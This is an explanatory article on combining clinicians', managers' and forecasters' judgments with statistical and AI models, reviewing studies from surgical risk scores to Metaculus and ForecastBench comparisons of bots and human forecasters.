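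The researchers tested the formula only on the patients they had used to fit it. They refitted it on 1,000 random resamples of those patients to estimate how much this had inflated the AUROC, and corrected it accordingly. This accounts for overfitting, but it can't show how the formula would perform in another country or ten years later. SORT overstated risk in this study, and Wong and colleagues think such tools lose calibration over time, so the formula may too.

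SORT also relies partly on human judgment, because one of its inputs is a physical fitness grade that the anaesthetist assigns. The regression therefore measures what a team's overall impression adds to a score that already includes one of the team's simpler judgments.

An American study had already found a similar gain in 1995. William Knaus and colleagues published the SUPPORT model, which predicts whether seriously ill hospital patients will survive for 180 days. They developed it on 4,301 patients and tested it on 4,028 others, whose doctors also gave estimates. The model discriminated about as well as the doctors, with an AUROC of 0.78, and was slightly better calibrated. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.82 and identified more patients whose chance of survival was very high or very low.

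### Physicians who kept their verdicts

In both studies, the human and the model were about equally good. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reported similarly close performance and also examined what physicians did with the model's number.

Haematologists at Stanford who had ordered a costly test for mutations linked to blood cancers estimated the chance that it would find a harmful mutation. The researchers had trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 3,472 earlier orders to make the same estimate. The model had an AUROC of 0.77 and the haematologists 0.78. Averaging the two sets of probabilities left discrimination about the same.

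The physicians' and the model's estimates were on the same side of 50% in more than 70% of cases. For the remaining cases, the researchers asked other haematologists for an estimate before and after showing them the model's. The haematologists changed only 20% of these estimates, and none of the changes crossed 50%.

The researchers tested averaging separately, with no need for anyone to change their mind:

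| Forecast | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering physician alone | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Average of two physicians | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Average of physician and model | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.35 |

The average with the model has the best score, but the intervals overlap heavily. The scores appear to cover only the disputed cases, and there would be fewer than 30 of those among the 100 cases the study planned.

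Much of the improvement could also come simply from pulling overconfident forecasts towards the middle. The ordering physicians very often gave a probability above 90%. If a physician says 95% and the model gives 30%, the average is 62.5%, which receives a much smaller penalty when the physician is wrong. Even answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Before adopting the average, a hospital would want to know whether it beats the model alone on the same cases.

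There is better evidence that the physicians and the model each had information the other lacked. One of the researchers reviewed the largest disagreements and found that in some, the physician was overconfident or had overlooked part of the patient's history. In others, the model lacked outside records and written notes that mentioned earlier mutation tests. But their information also overlapped. One of the model's most useful inputs was a prescription for allopurinol, a drug that doctors often give during leukaemia treatment, so the model's predictions partly reflected the physicians' own conclusions.

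Kim and colleagues suggest asking the physician for a probability first, averaging it with the model's, and showing the physician the average. The physician could still ignore the average, but it would at least include their own judgment.

### Clinical hunches that added nothing

*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (Pontén, Flygare and colleagues, 2024) found no gain from adding human judgment to a model. The study covered 138 Swedish adolescents who had been injuring themselves and took part in a 12-week online therapy. After meeting each patient in person, a clinician used their "clinical hunch" to predict whether the patient would have stopped self-injuring by a month after treatment. A random forest made the same prediction from 44 facts recorded at the start.

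The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the model 67%. Predicting that everyone would stop would have been right 49% of the time. When the researchers gave the model the clinicians' predictions as an input, its accuracy was 65%. The drop from 67% amounts to about three patients, so adding the predictions made no clear difference.

Pontén and colleagues take this as a sign that clinical intuition adds nothing to rich data about a patient. That is possible here, because they chose the model's inputs to match what the clinicians knew. But the clinicians' predictions had little chance to improve the model. Each time a tree in the forest divides the patients, it considers only about six of the 45 inputs, chosen at random, so the clinician's prediction was usually left out. A regression with two inputs, like the one in the surgical study, would have been a fairer test.

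The clinicians were right about some patients the model got wrong, though the paper's figures conflict on how many. Its count of agreements implies that the clinicians and the model disagreed about 74 patients, but its significance test implies about 44, with the clinicians right about 20 of them and the model right about 24. It was hard to tell when to believe the clinicians. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100%, but the researchers found no clear relation between confidence and accuracy. With only 130 predictions, the researchers couldn't rule out a modest one. The clinicians also showed no sign of improving as they saw more patients.

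A yes-or-no hunch adds very little information to a formula when the confidence attached to it is uninformative. The surgical teams, however, gave graded estimates, and patients in the higher bands died more often.

### What a gut estimate contains

Palliative care clinicians often have to make gut estimates of survival, based on experience and intuition. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) collected predictions from an estimated 431 doctors and 777 nurses about 1,833 patients with incurable cancer. Clinicians made about two thirds of their assessments within a week of first meeting the patient.

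The clinicians estimated each patient's probability of surviving for various periods. The last column below shows the score for using the true survival rate as every patient's probability, which no doctor could have known in advance.

| Days ahead | Doctors' average estimate | Patients who survived | Doctors' Brier score | Score for the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 0.016 | 0.024 |
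| 7 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| 30 | 58.2% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.239 |
| 60 | 43.1% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.245 |

The doctors' estimates were close to the survival rates on average, and their Brier scores show that they could also distinguish patients who were likely to survive from those who were not. At 30 days, their score was about 29% lower (better) than the score from giving every patient the base rate. The nurses did slightly worse, with a score of 0.192.

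The same clinicians looked less accurate when they chose a category instead of giving a probability. Each doctor and nurse pair also gave a joint estimate of whether the patient would live for days, weeks or months, and 61.9% of these estimates were right. Of the 697 wrong estimates, 503 were too optimistic, whereas the doctors' probabilities were, if anything, slightly pessimistic. A hospital that wants to use gut estimates in a formula should therefore ask for probabilities instead of categories.

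The doctors were also cautious about predicting death within a week. When they did, they were right 77% of the time, but they identified only 37% of the patients who died that soon. A model could help by finding some of the others.

These results show that gut estimates contain information, but not whether a model already has it. The same question applies to research on GPs and cancer. In a 2020 review, Claire Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when a GP had recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong. GPs described the feeling as a rapid summing-up of what patients said and how they looked and behaved. In a 2016 Dutch study by Gé Donker and colleagues, 35% of the patients who gave their GP such a feeling turned out to have cancer.

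The most common triggers in the Dutch study were weight loss and a visit from someone who rarely came to the surgery. A model with access to the practice's records could measure both, so it may have the information behind a GP's feeling even when the GP can't explain that feeling. A model is less likely to have information about a patient's colour or how different they seem from last year. Only a regression that includes both the GP's feeling and a model's score can show how much the feeling adds, and the answer will change as models get access to more of the record.

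### Managers, stock analysts and neuroscientists

In business, the best-known case for combining is a 1990 paper by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, who recommend equal weights in its subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager". They compared managers with statistical models on five forecasting tasks, which involved catalogue sales of fashion items and the share of coupons customers would redeem. Combining the two did better than either alone on every task, and on average explained nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better single source.

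Blattberg and Hoch argued that models and managers have different weaknesses. A model applies its weights consistently but can't account for anything outside its data, while a manager is inconsistent and biased but may notice that a colour is going out of fashion. Giving their estimates equal weight also doesn't require a record of past cases, which is useful to a company with few of them.

That rule dates from a time when models used small company databases. More recent results vary with the task. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in retail in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast covered a short period. It also describes a scheduling study in which combining experts with AI gave more accurate estimates of how long tasks would take.

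In a 2024 study, Sean Cao and colleagues built an AI analyst that read company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, and it predicted stock returns better than most human analysts. Human analysts did better where knowledge of the company mattered most, such as at firms in financial distress or with many intangible assets. When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs, accuracy improved and extreme errors became much rarer.

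Forecasts of new ventures gave a different result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 20 language models. Combining it with the best human evaluator produced a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than Gemini achieved alone. Larger groups of models and people also did worse than Gemini. But this comparison puts combining at a disadvantage, because anyone choosing a model before the outcomes were known might have picked one of the other 19.

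Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested whether people can improve the judgments of models that are more accurate than they are. They used BrainBench, which shows the forecaster two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one with the real results and one with results changed by GPT-4. The data included 503 judgments from 171 neuroscientists on 100 such pairs, and answers from three Llama 2 language models. Each model chose the version whose text was less surprising under its probabilities, and the size of the difference measured its confidence.

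The formula is a logistic regression with one input per team member. Each input is the member's confidence, positive if they chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. Each member's weight is fitted on the other test cases. When a neuroscientist and a model disagree, a confident choice by the model can therefore outweigh a cautious one by the neuroscientist, and vice versa.

The neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time, less often than any of the models, but adding a neuroscientist still improved every team of one, two or three models. The neuroscientists were right 82% of the time when their confidence was high and 63% when it was low. When the researchers ignored confidence and used only the answers, adding a neuroscientist no longer helped reliably.

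The researchers also applied the formula to the distorted photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Adding a person helped there too, but ignoring confidence made no difference. So confidence is worth recording, though it won't matter for every task.

The neuroscience result is weak evidence about today's best models. Yáñez and colleagues used Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and passed over stronger models because people can add less to a model that far outperforms them. They also used the question set with the smaller gap between humans and models.

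### Human crowds and AI forecasters

The best AI systems now predict world events about as well as the best people do. The clearest evidence comes from tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, where bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals said 80%, the bots said 79%, and the event happened, the bots would score −1.3.

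| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four individual places, though in spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

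The spring results suggest that the two teams make different mistakes, which would favour combining their forecasts. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Only a test of the averaged forecasts could show whether they beat both teams.

The other main benchmark is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against a fixed set of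 past forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

ForecastBench also shows that an AI's forecast can already include human judgment. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price, which reflects what traders believe. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they had received, and that none reliably beat it. A system that mostly copies the price can look very skilled, but averaging its forecast with the market price would count the traders' opinion twice.

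Combining can still work when the AI forms its own view. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system that searches the news, makes several independent forecasts and reconciles them. The system was less accurate than the prices set by the crowd of traders in busy prediction markets, but a combination of its forecasts and those prices was more accurate than the prices alone.

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared averaging human and model forecasts with letting the models revise their own. They first showed that the combined forecasts of 12 language models could rival those of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. They then gave two models the crowd's median forecast and let them update. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging their original forecasts with the crowd's was more accurate still. So for language models, as for doctors, revising a forecast after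 seeing another can be less accurate than averaging the two.

For yes-or-no questions, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests calling in a second person when the first person and the AI disagree. Across six datasets, including one on geopolitical forecasting, this method was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and cost 28% to 44% less.

Combining a model's forecast with another model's sometimes helps less than combining it with a person's. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading language models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding more of them helps little. A larger team doesn't help by itself either. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, much worse than the top ten.

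People can also go wrong when they choose how to use an AI. In a forecasting experiment in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), the AI alone had an average error of 5.5. The 24 participants who mostly handed the task to the AI had an average error of 10.4, better than people working without AI but worse than the AI alone. Nine others made their own guess and used the AI to check it. Their average error was 31.7, worse than people working without AI. This group was very small, and its members chose their own method, so they may have been weaker forecasters to begin with.
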